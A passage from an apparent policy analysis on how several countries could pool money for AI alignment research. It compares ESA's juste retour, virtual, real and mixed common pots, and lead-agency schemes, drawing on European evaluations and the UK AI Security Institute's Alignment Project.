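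Exceptions included Austria and Norway, which supported the German company Isar Aerospace, and Denmark, which put its entire €8 million into the British company Orbex. Orbex then went out of business, after five governments had assigned it a total of €34.9 million. ISS Tracker's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo* reported that this money, like the unassigned British money, had no settled use. In a merged fund, the agency could have given the money to the next-best proposal.

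The first contracts followed in August 2026, 17 months after the call for proposals. ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) lists three, worth between €158.9 million and €197.8 million, and each company's home country is the main funder.

Ministers were also due to vote on a revised policy for the whole agency in November 2025. ESA's account of the meeting lists two resolutions, one on Europe's future in space and one on the compulsory budget, but no decision on geographical return. Two weeks later, ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher (2025), wrote in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* that ESA "will also update" its rules on procurement and geographical return, so the general reform was evidently still to come. ESA's (2026) summary of the October 2026 Council meeting does not mention geographical return either.

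### Why the European Research Council has no quotas

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, does not use juste retour. Panels of scientists rank proposals on quality, and the ERC funds the best ones. Applicants can be of any nationality, as long as they will work in the EU or in a country that has joined the EU's research programme. No country is guaranteed a minimum, and some win very little.

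Governments accept this because they fund the ERC through the EU's general budget, to which they contribute mostly in proportion to national income. They negotiate the whole budget for seven years at a time, and it also pays for farming, poorer regions and much else. A country whose scientists win few grants may receive far more in regional aid than it loses on research. At ESA, by contrast, a surplus in one programme can't offset a shortfall in another.

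The demand for a fair return now applies to the whole EU budget. In 2024, ten countries paid in more than they received and 17 received more than they paid, according to the Bundesbank's *Monthly Report on the 2024 EU budget*, which put Germany's net payment at €18 billion. Pascarella (2025) reports a figure of €13.1 billion from IW Köln, a German economic institute that publishes a list of net payers and recipients every year. The two figures measure different things, but both get attention in Germany. The EU also runs a separate "widening" programme for countries that do poorly in its research competitions. ERAC's *Capitalising on excellence and overcoming the innovation divide*, an opinion from a committee of national research officials, calls for better data on how that programme is working.

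Countries outside the EU have no EU farm payments or regional aid to offset their losses on research funding. The UK pays separately to take part in the EU's research programme, and it negotiated compensation in case its researchers win far less than it pays in. The UK, Canada and Australia, which pool money for alignment research, also have no other shared payments to offset a loss. They have no common treasury, so each country's contribution to a joint fund is visible in its national budget.

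### The rule applied to alignment research

Alignment funding already has something like juste retour, since Canada's money in the Alignment Project goes to Canadian projects. This is easy to defend in the Canadian parliament, and it does little harm as long as Canada has enough good projects to fund.

Juste retour becomes a problem when countries with few qualified teams want to join. Alignment researchers probably cluster around the leading AI companies and a few universities, mostly in the US and the UK. Suppose five countries each pay 20 million into a fund, and most of the best proposals come from country A.

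| Country | Pays in | Wins on merit | Wins with a minimum return of 0.9 | Pays and wins under fair contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |

With a minimum return of 0.9, the fund has to move 39 million from country A to proposals that ranked lower. How much this matters depends on how much worse those proposals are. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and some of those were presumably nearly as good as the ones it funded. But country E may have no alignment researchers, in which case 18 million would go to people who are new to the subject or who have relabelled their existing work.

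Fair contribution avoids this by leaving the ranking unchanged. The last column shows the result if no country will pay more than 20 million. Countries C, D and E then pay only for what their researchers win, and the fund shrinks to 55 million. It would stay at 100 million only if A agreed to pay 65 million, and A could do that without a joint fund. Fair contribution works best when the countries with good teams are also willing to pay. In the Launcher Challenge they mostly were, because a rocket company brings jobs and its home government wants it to succeed.

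Juste retour is also harder to apply when a fund makes few grants. ESA has billions of euros in contracts to distribute, and a large rocket or satellite can be divided into parts for firms in a dozen countries. If the Alignment Project's £27 million were split equally among 60 projects, each would get £450,000. A country that contributed £450,000 would have a coefficient of 1 if it won one grant and 0 if it won none. The fund could meet a minimum coefficient only by averaging over several years, or by asking teams to add partners from countries below the minimum. A mathematical proof is harder to divide than a rocket, so some of those partners would be included mainly for their nationality.

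The coefficient also leaves out most of what a country gains from alignment research. For a space ministry, the contract is a large part of the benefit because it brings jobs and industrial skills. But Country E can use A's published alignment results even if it wins no grants, and it could gain expertise more cheaply by sending researchers to work with A's teams. A minister in E might still struggle to explain this to a parliament that sees 20 million leave and no grants come back. A virtual common pot avoids this problem because E's money never leaves the country.

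## Virtual common pots, in which each country pays only its own researchers

In a virtual common pot, each country's money goes only to its own researchers. However, most joint calls are for teams from several countries, and a team can miss out on a grant because one member's government has run out of money for the call.

### From pledge to grant

Most of the evidence comes from Eurostars, the programme for small firms, and from ERA-NET Cofund. Cofund was part of the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. It added EU money to joint calls that networks of national funders ran on subjects such as rare diseases and water. A typical call has six steps.

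1. Each national funder pledges a budget for its own researchers.
2. The funders publish one call text with a common topic and deadline, and each adds its national rules on who may apply.
3. Teams send in short outlines, and each funder checks whether the applicants from its country are eligible.
4. The teams that pass write full proposals, and one international panel scores them.
5. The funders put all the proposals in one list by score.
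6. They go down the list and fund each project whose partners' countries all still have money. Each partner gets its grant from its own national funder.

ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015), a survey by the EU-funded support service for these networks, warns funders not to rely on links to national rules, because applicants don't read them carefully and then turn out to be ineligible. It also advises each country to pledge enough for more than one project, since a country that can fund only one will block every lower-ranked team that includes its researchers. The process is also slow, with one network expecting its projects to start in the 11th or 12th month of the call and another in the 18th.

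If one country can't afford a project on the list, Eurostars skips that project and continues down the list. Under Cofund, the list stops at the first such project, at least for calculating the European Commission's contribution.

### Eight grants for six proposals

Hünermund and Licht illustrate the last step with four countries, A to D, that can each afford two grants. Six teams apply, and every partner in a team needs one grant. Czarnitzki and Hünermund use the same example in *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies*.

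| Rank | Partners' countries | Virtual pot | Grants left in A, B, C, D (virtual pot) | Real pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, B | Funded | 1, 0, 2, 2 | Funded |
| 2 | B, B, C | B has no money | 1, 0, 2, 2 | Funded |
| 3 | A, C | Funded | 0, 0, 1, 2 | Funded |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A and B have no money | 0, 0, 1, 2 | Pot is empty |
| 5 | C, D, D | Funded | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Pot is empty |
| 6 | A, C, D | No country has money | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Pot is empty |

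The virtual pot funds proposals 1, 3 and 5, with an average rank of 3. A real pot funds proposals 1, 2 and 3, with an average rank of 2. Both pay for eight grants, but the grants go to different countries.

| Country | Grants it pays for | Grants its researchers get, virtual pot | Grants its researchers get, real pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

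Under the real pot, country D pays for two grants and its researchers get none, while B's researchers get four. The return coefficients are 0 for D and 2 for B. Under the virtual pot, every country has a coefficient of 1, but the fifth-best proposal wins funding and the second-best does not.

The virtual pot also spends all its money here, partly by luck. If the fifth team had included a partner from A instead of the one from C, A would have had no money left to fund it. Proposals 5 and 6 would then both fail, leaving C and D with three of the eight grants unspent. The absorption rate, the share of the planned budget that funders award, would be 62.5%. Under Cofund's stricter rule, the list would end at the gap in second place, and only the first project would count towards the Commission's contribution.

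### Pledges that countries don't spend

*Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020* (Gøtke, Amanatidou and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the first 27 Cofund networks, which planned to spend €728.5 million. The European Commission was to provide 30.2% of this and the participating countries the rest. An average of 16 countries joined each call, up from ten under the previous EU programme.

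Eleven of the networks had chosen their projects in time for the evaluation.

| Subject of the call | Planned, € million | Awarded, € million | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart cities | 26.6 | 18.7 | 70% |
| Smart electricity grids | 40.6 | 30.9 | 76% |
| Offshore wind | 31.6 | 24.3 | 77% |
| Water | 15.2 | 14.7 | 97% |
| Cancer | 17.7 | 17.2 | 98% |
| Biodiversity | 34.6 | 33.7 | 98% |
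| Rare diseases | 19.7 | 19.8 | 101% |
| Systems medicine | 12.1 | 13.0 | 107% |
| Uses of the past (humanities) | 17.6 | 19.6 | 112% |
| Sustainable agriculture | 12.1 | 14.6 | 120% |
| Neurodegenerative diseases | 26.8 | 35.9 | 134% |
| Total | 254.5 | 242.4 | 95% |

The 95% total averages very different results, so it may overstate how well the design works. The three calls at the top of the table, all from the EU's energy programme, left €24.9 million unspent. The other eight together awarded €12.8 million more than planned, but this did not help applicants for energy grants. The highest figure came from the network on neurodegenerative diseases, which had halved its planned budget between its proposal and its grant agreement, so its members had money in reserve and a low target. Without that call, the total falls to 91%.

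These rates are probably better than a pure virtual pot would achieve, because many of the networks used part of the Commission's top-up to fill gaps in their lists.

Absorption can be low because a call attracts too few applicants, not only because one country's budget runs out and blocks the others. An offshore wind network told ERA-LEARN that it had received 14 first-stage applications and that its call was not oversubscribed. This was probably the offshore wind call in the table. If so, the call was short of applicants, and a real common pot might have had low absorption too.

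The differences between countries look more like a flaw in the design. Germany spent 152% of what it had planned, Denmark 132% and Ireland 127%. Of the 13 countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards, all but Poland, Estonia and Croatia spent less than half of what they had planned. The networks' coordinators told Gøtke and colleagues that the usual cause was a low success rate among proposals with researchers from those countries. In a virtual pot, nobody else can use the money those countries had set aside. The figures cover only 11 of the 62 calls the Commission expected to support, so later calls may have gone differently.

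Older and newer programmes had the same problem. In ERA-NET Plus, Cofund's predecessor, about 18% of the money went unspent. Gøtke and colleagues give this figure both as a share of the calls' budgets and as a share of the EU's contribution, which are equal if the EU pays a fixed proportion of what the countries award. In the second phase of Eurostars, from 2014 to 2021, the funders held an extra call to use up leftover money, but €31.4 million of the EU's commitment, or 10.9%, still remained, according to the European Commission's *Final Evaluation of Eurostars-2* (2024). The money was left over because the rankings didn't match the national budgets.

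Gøtke and colleagues advise networks to hold a reserve of at least 25%. If the countries must award €10 million to earn the Commission's full contribution, for example, they would pledge €12.5 million and could leave a fifth of that unspent without losing any EU money. All three energy calls fell short of their pledges by more than a fifth. The reserve also has to be in the right countries, since an extra pledge from a country whose researchers rarely win will probably go unspent too. Some agencies also find it very hard to pledge anything up to two years ahead, before the funders have settled the call's exact topic.

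### How networks prevent gaps

Some networks limit the number of proposals that one applicant may join. A more common solution is to limit second-stage invitations according to each country's budget. Networks in ERA-LEARN's survey invited full proposals worth between 2 and 3.5 times each country's budget. If a country has €1 million and the limit is three times its budget, its researchers can request a total of €3 million in full proposals. The country can then fund its winners if the panel picks about one in three.

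A third fix is for funders to add money after the first stage, when each can see how many of its researchers remain in the competition. At least three countries did this in the water call. Some funders also adjusted their budgets after seeing the final ranking, in some cases by half.

The rare diseases network E-Rare-3 first studied which funders had run short in earlier calls and which had money left. Those that had run short could pledge more or limit the amount for each team or project. The network also encouraged applicants to bring in partners from countries that usually had money left, and added selection criteria for this purpose. Some funders raised their budgets after the first stage. The network funded 19 of the 21 projects its reviewers recommended.

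That is a good result, but absorption only measures whether funders spent the money. In the four-country example, the funders spent everything and still passed over the second-best proposal. Some of the repairs move the loss to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see. A limit on invitations can remove a strong team from a popular country before the panel has read its full proposal. Extra credit for partners from certain countries changes the ranking and is a mild form of juste retour. One network planned to score proposals in broad bands so that several would tie and the funders could choose among them, but broad bands also hide real differences in quality. Of these repairs, only extra money closes a gap without turning away a better project, and it depends on a national funder having some to spare.

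### What the passed-over projects would have achieved

Hünermund and Czarnitzki's comparison of funded Eurostars firms with similarly ranked unfunded ones also gives an estimate of how much harm this loss of quality does. At least two independent experts assessed each application, and the programme combined their judgements into a score from 0 to 600. Projects below 400 were not eligible, and those with the highest scores were nearly always funded. The comparison uses the projects in between, where luck with national budgets could decide which of two equally good projects got a grant.

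Two firms in the same country could also have different funding outcomes, because each depended on its foreign partner's budget as well as its own country's. Comparing firms within a country avoids confusing the effect of a grant with the state of the national economy, as a comparison between countries would.

The method would fail if shrewd firms, which might have grown faster anyway, had chosen partners from countries with money to spare. *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production* (Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens) considers this unlikely, because Eurostars did not publish how national budgets compared with demand, and applicants said in a survey that they mostly chose partners they already knew or who could help them transfer technology.

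An early version of the study covered 1,192 small and medium-sized applicants from 2008 to 2011. Czarnitzki and Hünermund had employment figures for 761 of them, and 64% of those had received a grant. The average firm had 28 employees when it applied, and the average grant was about €233,000.

*Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program* (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2019) reports the final results. On average, the grants had no effect on jobs or sales. High-scoring projects did benefit, so the money would have done more if it had gone strictly to the highest-ranked projects. The paper estimates that a real common pot would have created 53% more jobs and led to 48% higher sales.

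Earlier versions gave smaller figures, partly because they measured something else. The early version put the grant money needed to create one job at €54,679 under the virtual pot and €41,847 under a real one, which is 23% less. *Estimating the local average treatment effect of R&D subsidies* (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2016) reported a saving of 27%. If each job costs 23% less, the same budget creates 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.30 times as many jobs. A conference draft with the same title (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2015) had reported extra jobs directly.

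| Version | Gain from a real pot, as reported | Extra jobs for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 conference draft | 19.4% more jobs | 19% |
| Early version with 761 firms | 23% lower cost per job | 30% |
| 2016 discussion paper | 27% lower cost per job | 37% |
| 2019 journal article | 53% more jobs | 53% |

The change of measure explains less than half of the difference between 27% and 53%, so the rest must come from revisions to the estimates. The 2019 figures are the ones to use because they are final and peer-reviewed, but an estimate that nearly tripled between drafts is better evidence of the direction than of the size. The 2015 draft also reported a large, positive average effect, whereas the 2019 version found no detectable effect for the average grant. The 53% is therefore an increase on a number of jobs that is itself very uncertain.

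### From small firms to basic research

Hünermund and colleagues used the same budget gaps to study 682 academic scientists who had applied to Eurostars together with firms. About half got a grant. The grants did not significantly raise the number of papers the scientists published, but papers with industry co-authors rose by about 25%. The scientists' choice of topics didn't change. So the method works for researchers as well as firms. But a real pot is better than a virtual one only if higher-ranked projects gain more from a grant than lower-ranked ones, and an average over all the scientists doesn't show whether they do.

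The link between score and success may be weaker for alignment research. Eurostars' experts scored novelty, technology and market potential, and it isn't surprising that firms with better market prospects hired more people. Alignment reviewers have no comparable measure, and if their rankings are poor, funding the fifth-ranked proposal instead of the second does little harm.

On the other hand, a few results may account for most of the value of research. If one project in fifty produces a training method that every developer adopts, and the panel can recognise such projects even slightly better than chance, a rule that passes over high-ranked proposals could lose far more value than it did in Eurostars. The 53% figure does not help predict the effect in either case.

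Eurostars projects needed partners in several countries, so a shortage in one country could block firms in another that had money. Many alignment projects need only one laboratory. If single laboratories could apply, an empty budget in one country would still block good proposals there, but it wouldn't stop other countries from funding their own.

### Why funders still choose it

Despite all this, 80% of European joint programming initiatives used virtual pots, according to a 2012 figure that Hünermund and Licht cite. Virtual pots largely avoid the argument about juste retour, and they let each funder keep its own grant rules, which reduces the need to change national laws. Some funders will commit their own money only to a virtual pot. The members of ERA-HDHL, a Cofund network on nutrition and health, agreed that none of them would ever have to put national funding into a real common pot.

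A virtual pot also gives governments a reason to pay. If a country pledges too little, its researchers miss out on grants, and they can see from the ranking that a lack of money was the reason. Greece committed no grants to the second phase of Eurostars, and no other country had to make up for it. A virtual pot therefore prevents countries from free-riding on each other's grants, but they can still use published results without helping to fund the research.

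Under this arrangement, teams that do well in the selection may still get nothing. An interim evaluation of the second phase of Eurostars identified this uncertainty as a key weakness, and the European Commission could not rule out that it had continued to the end of the programme.

In the 20 years to the end of 2024, European countries and their partners launched more than 900 joint calls and funded more than 11,000 international projects, according to ERA-LEARN's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Excluding EU money, national funders committed over €10.2 billion, or about €11 million per call. These totals cover all joint calls, not only those that used virtual common pots.

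The design also works outside the EU. Eureka runs the Eurostars programme, and its *Eurostars call for projects* (2025) lists national funders from Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the UK among those taking part. All four countries belong to the Network, so they could adapt a procedure they already know for a joint call on alignment.

Each country's budget would need to match what its researchers would win on merit. In the earlier five-country example, each country pledged 20 million, and country A's researchers would have won 65 million on merit but would get only 20 million from a virtual pot. The other four countries would spend all of their 80 million only if the panel accepted weaker proposals from their researchers, and country E, which had no winners, might spend nothing. Country A could fund more of the best work by raising its pledge, and its government could see from the ranking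 which proposals the extra money would fund.

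## Real and mixed common pots, in which money crosses borders

A real common pot would remove the ceiling on funding for country A's researchers. In the five-country example, the other four governments would pay for 45 million of the 65 million that A's researchers won on merit. This would buy them better research than they could find at home, but many funding agencies can't easily pay for research abroad, or don't want to.

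### How the money reaches a foreign university

NordForsk, an organisation in Oslo that funds research for the Nordic governments, usually runs its calls as real common pots. It awards about NOK 320 million a year. Its *Call and funding process* and its guidelines (NordForsk, 2023) describe the steps.

1. Research funders from at least three Nordic countries propose a topic, which takes them six months to a year.
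2. NordForsk's board approves the call and can add central money, up to a third of the budget.
3. Each national funder signs an agreement with NordForsk that fixes when it will pay its share.
4. NordForsk publishes one call with one set of rules, and international experts assess the proposals.
5. A committee with a chair and one member from each funder recommends projects, and the board decides.
6. NordForsk signs the contracts, pays the grants and monitors the projects.

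A Swedish agency therefore pays NordForsk, and NordForsk pays the Finnish university, so the agency never has to sign a grant with the university. The agency still needs the legal power to hand over public money that may be spent abroad. That power depends on each agency's founding law and budget rules, so countries that wanted to set up a real common pot would have to check them agency by agency. ERAC's *Recommendations on increasing the efficiency of implementation of partnerships* (2018), a report from the EU's committee of national research officials, mentions legal barriers to real common pots but doesn't list them, and calls for more analysis.

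Even when money crosses borders, national funders keep some duties, such as the reporting that EU state aid rules require when a grant supports a company.

### "No fair return", with some conditions

NordForsk describes its model as a common pot with "no fair return". According to the Research Council of Finland's *Nordic countries*, peer review decides what gets funded, "without quotas or comparisons between national contributions". Nobody calculates each country's return on its contribution. National funders have supplied two-thirds of the money since 2017, according to NordForsk, and the rest comes from the Nordic Council of Ministers, the governments' joint body.

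But other rules spread the money across countries. A team normally needs partners in at least three Nordic countries, so one country can't take a whole grant. The committee also considers "Nordic added value", the benefit of doing the work across the region. Experts interviewed for NordForsk's *Chapter 3* stressed that scientific quality comes first and that added value decides only between equally good applications. The three-country rule would probably harm alignment research more than this tie-breaker would, because a theory group at one university would have to recruit partners in two other countries before it could apply.

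Researchers from a Nordic country that pays nothing into a call can still join a team and receive money. But their university can't host the project, because NordForsk reserves that role for institutions in countries that pay. Its 2023 guidelines allowed a host in any Nordic country unless the call had a different rule. The current rules allow some free-riding but give universities a reason to want their government to contribute.

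Technopolis Group and the Danish Technological Institute reviewed NordForsk for the Nordic Council of Ministers in *Evaluation of NordForsk* (2022), and judged its performance "excellent" since 2018, when ministers gave it new principles to work by. The evaluators relied on documents, interviews and workshops with people from the Council, the national research councils and the universities, according to NordForsk's *Evaluation*. Most of these people oversee NordForsk, fund it or work for institutions that can win its grants. Their approval is good evidence that the funders are content, which matters because any of them can decline to join the pot, but it is weak evidence that the pot funds better research than a virtual one would. The evaluators also criticised how NordForsk is governed, how it steers its portfolio and how it measures its impact, and they asked for more systematic studies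 of its projects.

### Why Nordic funders accept it

NordForsk had examined its own success earlier, through NORDERA, an EU-funded project that ended in 2010. NordForsk's *Lessons learnt from Nordic Research coordination in the context of ERA* reports that nearly everyone interviewed used the word "trust". They also said the Nordic countries have similar academic standards, which presumably makes it easier for a Danish funder to let a panel send its money to Norway.

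The project's main example was the Top-level Research Initiative, a climate and energy programme worth €54 million over five years. The Nordic prime ministers had launched it, which made it awkward for an agency to back out. It was also new, so nobody had to merge an existing programme into it, and agencies could choose whether to join.

All of these things were true at once, so the Nordic case alone can't show which mattered. Trust does seem to matter, because when funders from outside the region join a NordForsk call, NordForsk prefers a virtual pot and doesn't let those funders use Nordic money to fill gaps. The wider European evidence is weaker. NORDERA's report says EU networks with many Nordic members used real pots "more often" than networks with none, but elsewhere it says "slightly more often".

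Small sums may also help explain why funders accept a real common pot, since a minister can more easily defend losing one million than twenty, but they clearly aren't enough. SAFEFOODERA, a food safety network of 24 countries with a total budget of only €3.7 million, paid for two calls partly from a common pot. The Nordic countries provided half of that pot and the other countries the rest, so non-Nordic funders will pool money too. But the average European joint call is also small, and most initiatives still chose virtual pots. The Top-level Research Initiative was several times larger and used a real one.

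NORDERA's report found no clear evidence that Nordic cooperation leads to better research. It also warns that cooperation within the region could do harm if it displaced more valuable work with partners elsewhere.

### Three calls for the humanities

HERA, a network of humanities funders, moved away from real common pots after running one successfully. If trust between funders grew with practice, HERA should have become readier to run another.

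In January 2009, 13 national research councils opened the HERA call with €16.4 million in a real common pot, about €4 million of it from the EU. The councils contributed an average of a little under €1 million each. HERA's *Final Report Summary* records 234 outlines and 55 full proposals. The review panels recommended 19, and HERA funded all of them for €16.3 million, without having to skip any because a country had run out of money.

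The European Science Foundation, as "handling agency", organised the selection, negotiated the contracts and paid each grant in full to the project leader, who could then manage the whole team's budget. It also checked the annual and final financial reports, while panel members and the funders' board assessed the research. The last contracts were ready in September 2010, 20 months after the call opened, which was longer than the 11 to 18 months that networks with mostly virtual pots expected.

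HERA's next call, in 2012, had 19 funders from 18 countries. HERA's *Periodic Report Summary 3* calls their €18.2 million a "virtual pot". The panel recommended 31 projects. HERA could fund only 18, and even that required an extra €1.4 million from four funders and some money left over from the first call. HERA doesn't explain the change of model. Some of the new funders, which included ones from Germany, Poland and Portugal, may have been unable or unwilling to pay for research abroad, but this is a guess.

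One network in ERA-LEARN's anonymised survey is probably HERA on its third call, since it used the same Irish agency to manage its grants. Each country's money funded its own researchers, and only the EU's top-up went into a real pot. HERA therefore seems to have moved from a real pot to a virtual one and then to a mixed one over three calls.

But it always kept the single grant. In 2012 a handling agency still paid each project leader the full amount, even though the pot was virtual. The network in the survey named this as its main lesson, because leaders controlled the whole budget. Who may receive a country's money and who manages the grant are separate decisions. In two European networks that ERAC describes, experts ranked the proposals, then the funders worked out what each country owed, and only then did they transfer the money to one agency. Researchers had one set of rules, one start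 date and one report to write, which they considered a major simplification.

### When every partner has its own funder

*NORFACE Evaluation for the Economic and Social Research Council*, by Abudu, Oliver and Sealey, documents the problems that a real common pot is meant to solve. NORFACE is a network of social science funders. The UK's social science funder commissioned the evaluation and published it in December 2024. It reviewed 40 of the 57 projects from six programmes that began between 2007 and 2020, using project reports and interviews with grant holders, the funder's staff and one programme coordinator. The interviewees described money that came through their national funders rather than as a single grant, so the evaluation doesn't test a real pot.

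One project had eight partners working under eight sets of national budget rules. Grants within the same team started on different dates, so the partners' schedules did not match. Some funders extended grants when projects needed more time and others refused, so part of a team could continue after the rest had run out of money. The Dutch funder paid for contract researchers but not for senior researchers' time. One applicant waited many months for a one-month extension. Delays like these could leave an alignment team studying a model that nobody uses any more.

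Researchers also saw an advantage in each team having its own budget from its own funder, because this made the partners more equal than in schemes where a lead country receives the money and hands it out. HERA's single grant lacks this advantage, since it gives the project leader control over everyone else's funding.

The evaluation's comparison with other grants is less useful. It compares an average of 34 publications per project with 14.26 publications per £1 million for the Fund for International Collaboration, another British scheme. Abudu and colleagues acknowledge that their cost data were too poor to convert between the two measures. The average also looks wrong. They counted 1,062 publications from 40 projects, or about 27 each, and 34 would be right only if they had left out the nine or so least productive or unfinished projects. At 27 publications each, NORFACE did better than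 the other scheme only if its projects cost less than about £1.9 million on average. In any case, publication counts are weak evidence of research quality.

### Keeping back part of the money

In Europe's mixed pots, the money that crosses borders is usually the European Commission's top-up. Suppose countries A to D can fund eight grants between them, and the top-up pays for four more. The network can give each country one of the four in advance, or hold them all back until the ranking shows which countries have run out of their own money.

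| Rank | Partners' countries | Top-up shared out | Top-up kept back | Real pot of 12 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, B | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | B, B, C | B is one grant short | Funded, with two grants from the top-up | Funded |
| 3 | A, C | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | Funded | Top-up is one grant short | Funded |
| 5 | C, D, D | Funded | Funded, with one grant from the top-up | Pot is empty |
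| 6 | A, C, D | No country has money | Top-up is two grants short | Pot is empty |

Dividing the top-up among the countries creates a larger virtual pot that still passes over the second-best proposal. Holding the top-up back allows that proposal to be funded, so the highest-ranked proposal to miss out is the fourth. Each country's own two grants still go to its own researchers. This is slightly worse than a real pot, which would have funded the top four proposals, and it leaves one grant unspent.

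Of the nine networks that answered ERA-LEARN's survey, two-thirds planned to keep back between 30% and 50% of the EU top-up to fill gaps and share out the rest. The other third planned to pool all of it, accepting that some funders might get no EU money. Since the top-up could be at most 33% of what a call spent, a network that kept back 30% to 50% of it would pool at most 10% to 17% of the call's budget.

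An early version of the Eurostars study simulated a much larger mixed pot, with half the money in common and the other half reserved for each country's own firms. The table shows the grant money needed to create one job.

| Design | Cost per job |
|---|---|
| Virtual pot | €54,679 |
| Half virtual, half real | €42,746 |
| Real pot | €41,847 |

In the simulation, the half-and-half pot achieved 93% of a real pot's saving, because national money can pay for most projects and common money is needed only where a country has run out. These estimates changed a lot between drafts, so 93% is a rough figure. The simulation also doesn't show how well a pot of 10% to 17% would work, and a reserve that small could run out after covering a few gaps.

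Filling gaps rewards countries for pledging too little. In the example, B's researchers win four grants and B pays for two. If B had pledged enough for only one, the top-up would have had to cover three. One network in the survey therefore ruled that no country could take more from the common pot than it had put in. Under that rule, B could still get its two extra grants, but not a third. The same network limited gap-filling to half of the top-up and said it would reconsider both limits if they stopped it from funding good projects.

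An alignment fund could copy this design only if someone supplied the top-up. The UK, Canada and Australia have no central body like the EU's or the Nordic countries' to supply it, so they would have to set aside part of their national contributions, as in the Eurostars simulation, or find a donor.

### Why European funders rejected a general real pot

In 2018 an ERAC working group considered whether European joint calls should manage national funds in common, notably through a real common pot, and concluded that the idea was "not supported". It had surveyed national officials (32 replies), funding agencies (213) and researchers (216). Close to 80% or more of the officials and agencies wanted central systems for submitting and evaluating proposals and for reporting on projects, but only a minority of either group wanted a central system to collect and distribute the money. The working group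 also saw "too many legal, administrative and political barriers". It quotes an earlier EU evaluation, which found that most national funders were only able, or willing, to invest through a virtual pot, despite its inefficiencies.

Of the researchers, 80% said that different national rules made grants complicated to manage, 74% reported trouble because national money arrived at different times, and 59% complained of double reporting. These answers aren't necessarily an argument against the funders, because a real pot isn't the only way to fix such problems. HERA's single grant deals with the paperwork while leaving each country's money with its own researchers, and the working group recommended exploring single grant agreements for that reason. But only money that crosses borders can stop a call from passing over its best proposals, and the survey didn't cover how much better the research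 would have to be to justify sending money abroad.

The legal objection is real, but it does not apply everywhere, since the Nordic agencies pay into a common pot every year and 13 councils did so for HERA. The agencies that raised it may also have had an interest in doing so, because they would lose work and control to a central structure. They were less keen than the officials on central structures of any kind.

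ERAC was also looking for rules that could suit nearly every country in Europe, including those whose agencies can't spend abroad. A fund for alignment research doesn't need to include everyone, so it could start with the few agencies that can already legally pool their money. Others could join through a virtual pot, as funders from outside the Nordic region do with NordForsk.

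## One agency running a fund for several countries

A funding agency that can't legally send money abroad can still let a foreign agency choose projects on its behalf. Under a lead-agency agreement, a team with members in two countries sends one proposal to one of the two national funders. That funder evaluates the proposal, and if it approves, the other funder accepts the decision and pays for the researchers in its own country.

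Without an agreement, the team would have to apply to both funders and be approved by each. If each approved one proposal in four and they decided independently, the team's chance would be one in sixteen. Expert panels usually agree to some extent, so the real chance would be better, but still worse than one in four. With a single evaluation, the team has to succeed only once, and the proposal needs one set of reviewers.

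### Weave and the agreement it grew from

The main research funders of Germany, Austria and Switzerland had an early agreement of this kind, known as D-A-CH after the three countries' international codes. In 2020 about a dozen European funders extended the idea in a scheme called Weave, which covers projects with researchers in two or three of the participating countries. An application has four steps.

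1. The researchers write one proposal and send it to the lead agency, usually the funder in the main applicant's country.
2. The lead agency evaluates it under its normal rules, generally alongside proposals from purely national teams.
3. The other funders check that their own researchers are eligible and that the costs are allowed.
4. If the lead agency approves the project, each funder pays its own researchers.

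As in a virtual common pot, no money crosses a border, but Weave's funders don't have to organise a joint call or pledge budgets for one in advance. The partner funders promise to follow the lead agency's decisions, so they can't fully control what they spend. If a German panel approves ten projects with Austrian members, the Austrian funder has to find the money for all ten.

An agency can more easily promise to fund another agency's choices when the two have similar standards. Suppose agency A approves 30% of proposals and agency B approves 15%. A team with members in both countries could double its chances by choosing A as the lead agency, and B would then be paying for projects that its own panel might have turned down. Requiring the lead agency to be from the main applicant's country limits this, although a team can sometimes change its main applicant.

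Success rates for lead-agency proposals are hard to compare across funders, and there appears to be no evaluation as careful as the Eurostars study. The main argument for Weave is therefore that teams apply once instead of twice. Weave would also do little about the underfunding of alignment research, because it sets no money aside for any subject. Alignment proposals would compete with chemistry and history proposals for the same national budgets, and a team based in a single country would gain nothing from Weave.

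### How the Alignment Project grew

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) alone runs the Alignment Project, which funds only alignment research. AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and nine partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, and private investment in companies working on alignment.

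By November, AISI had more good proposals than it could fund. Irving (2025), then its chief scientist, wrote on social media that about 100 applications were very promising and that the project was £13 million to £17 million short. By February 2026, six more backers had joined and the total had risen from £15 million to £27 million.

That nearly closed the gap, but AISI funded 60 projects rather than 100. If the shortfall was on top of the original £15 million, funding all 100 would have cost £28 million to £32 million. The coalition had raised at least 84% of that sum but funded only 59% of the shortlist. The final reviewers may have rejected some proposals on quality, or the funded projects may have needed larger grants than the rest. Part of the £27 million may also have been computing credits or investment, which can't pay a university researcher's salary.

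It is unclear how much of the £27 million was cash. In August 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) listed Amazon's credits as an addition to the £15 million, while the British announcement presented them as part of what the fund offered. If the £27 million includes £5 million of credits, public money can account for at most £16.4 million of it, rather than £21.4 million.

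### What each partner gave

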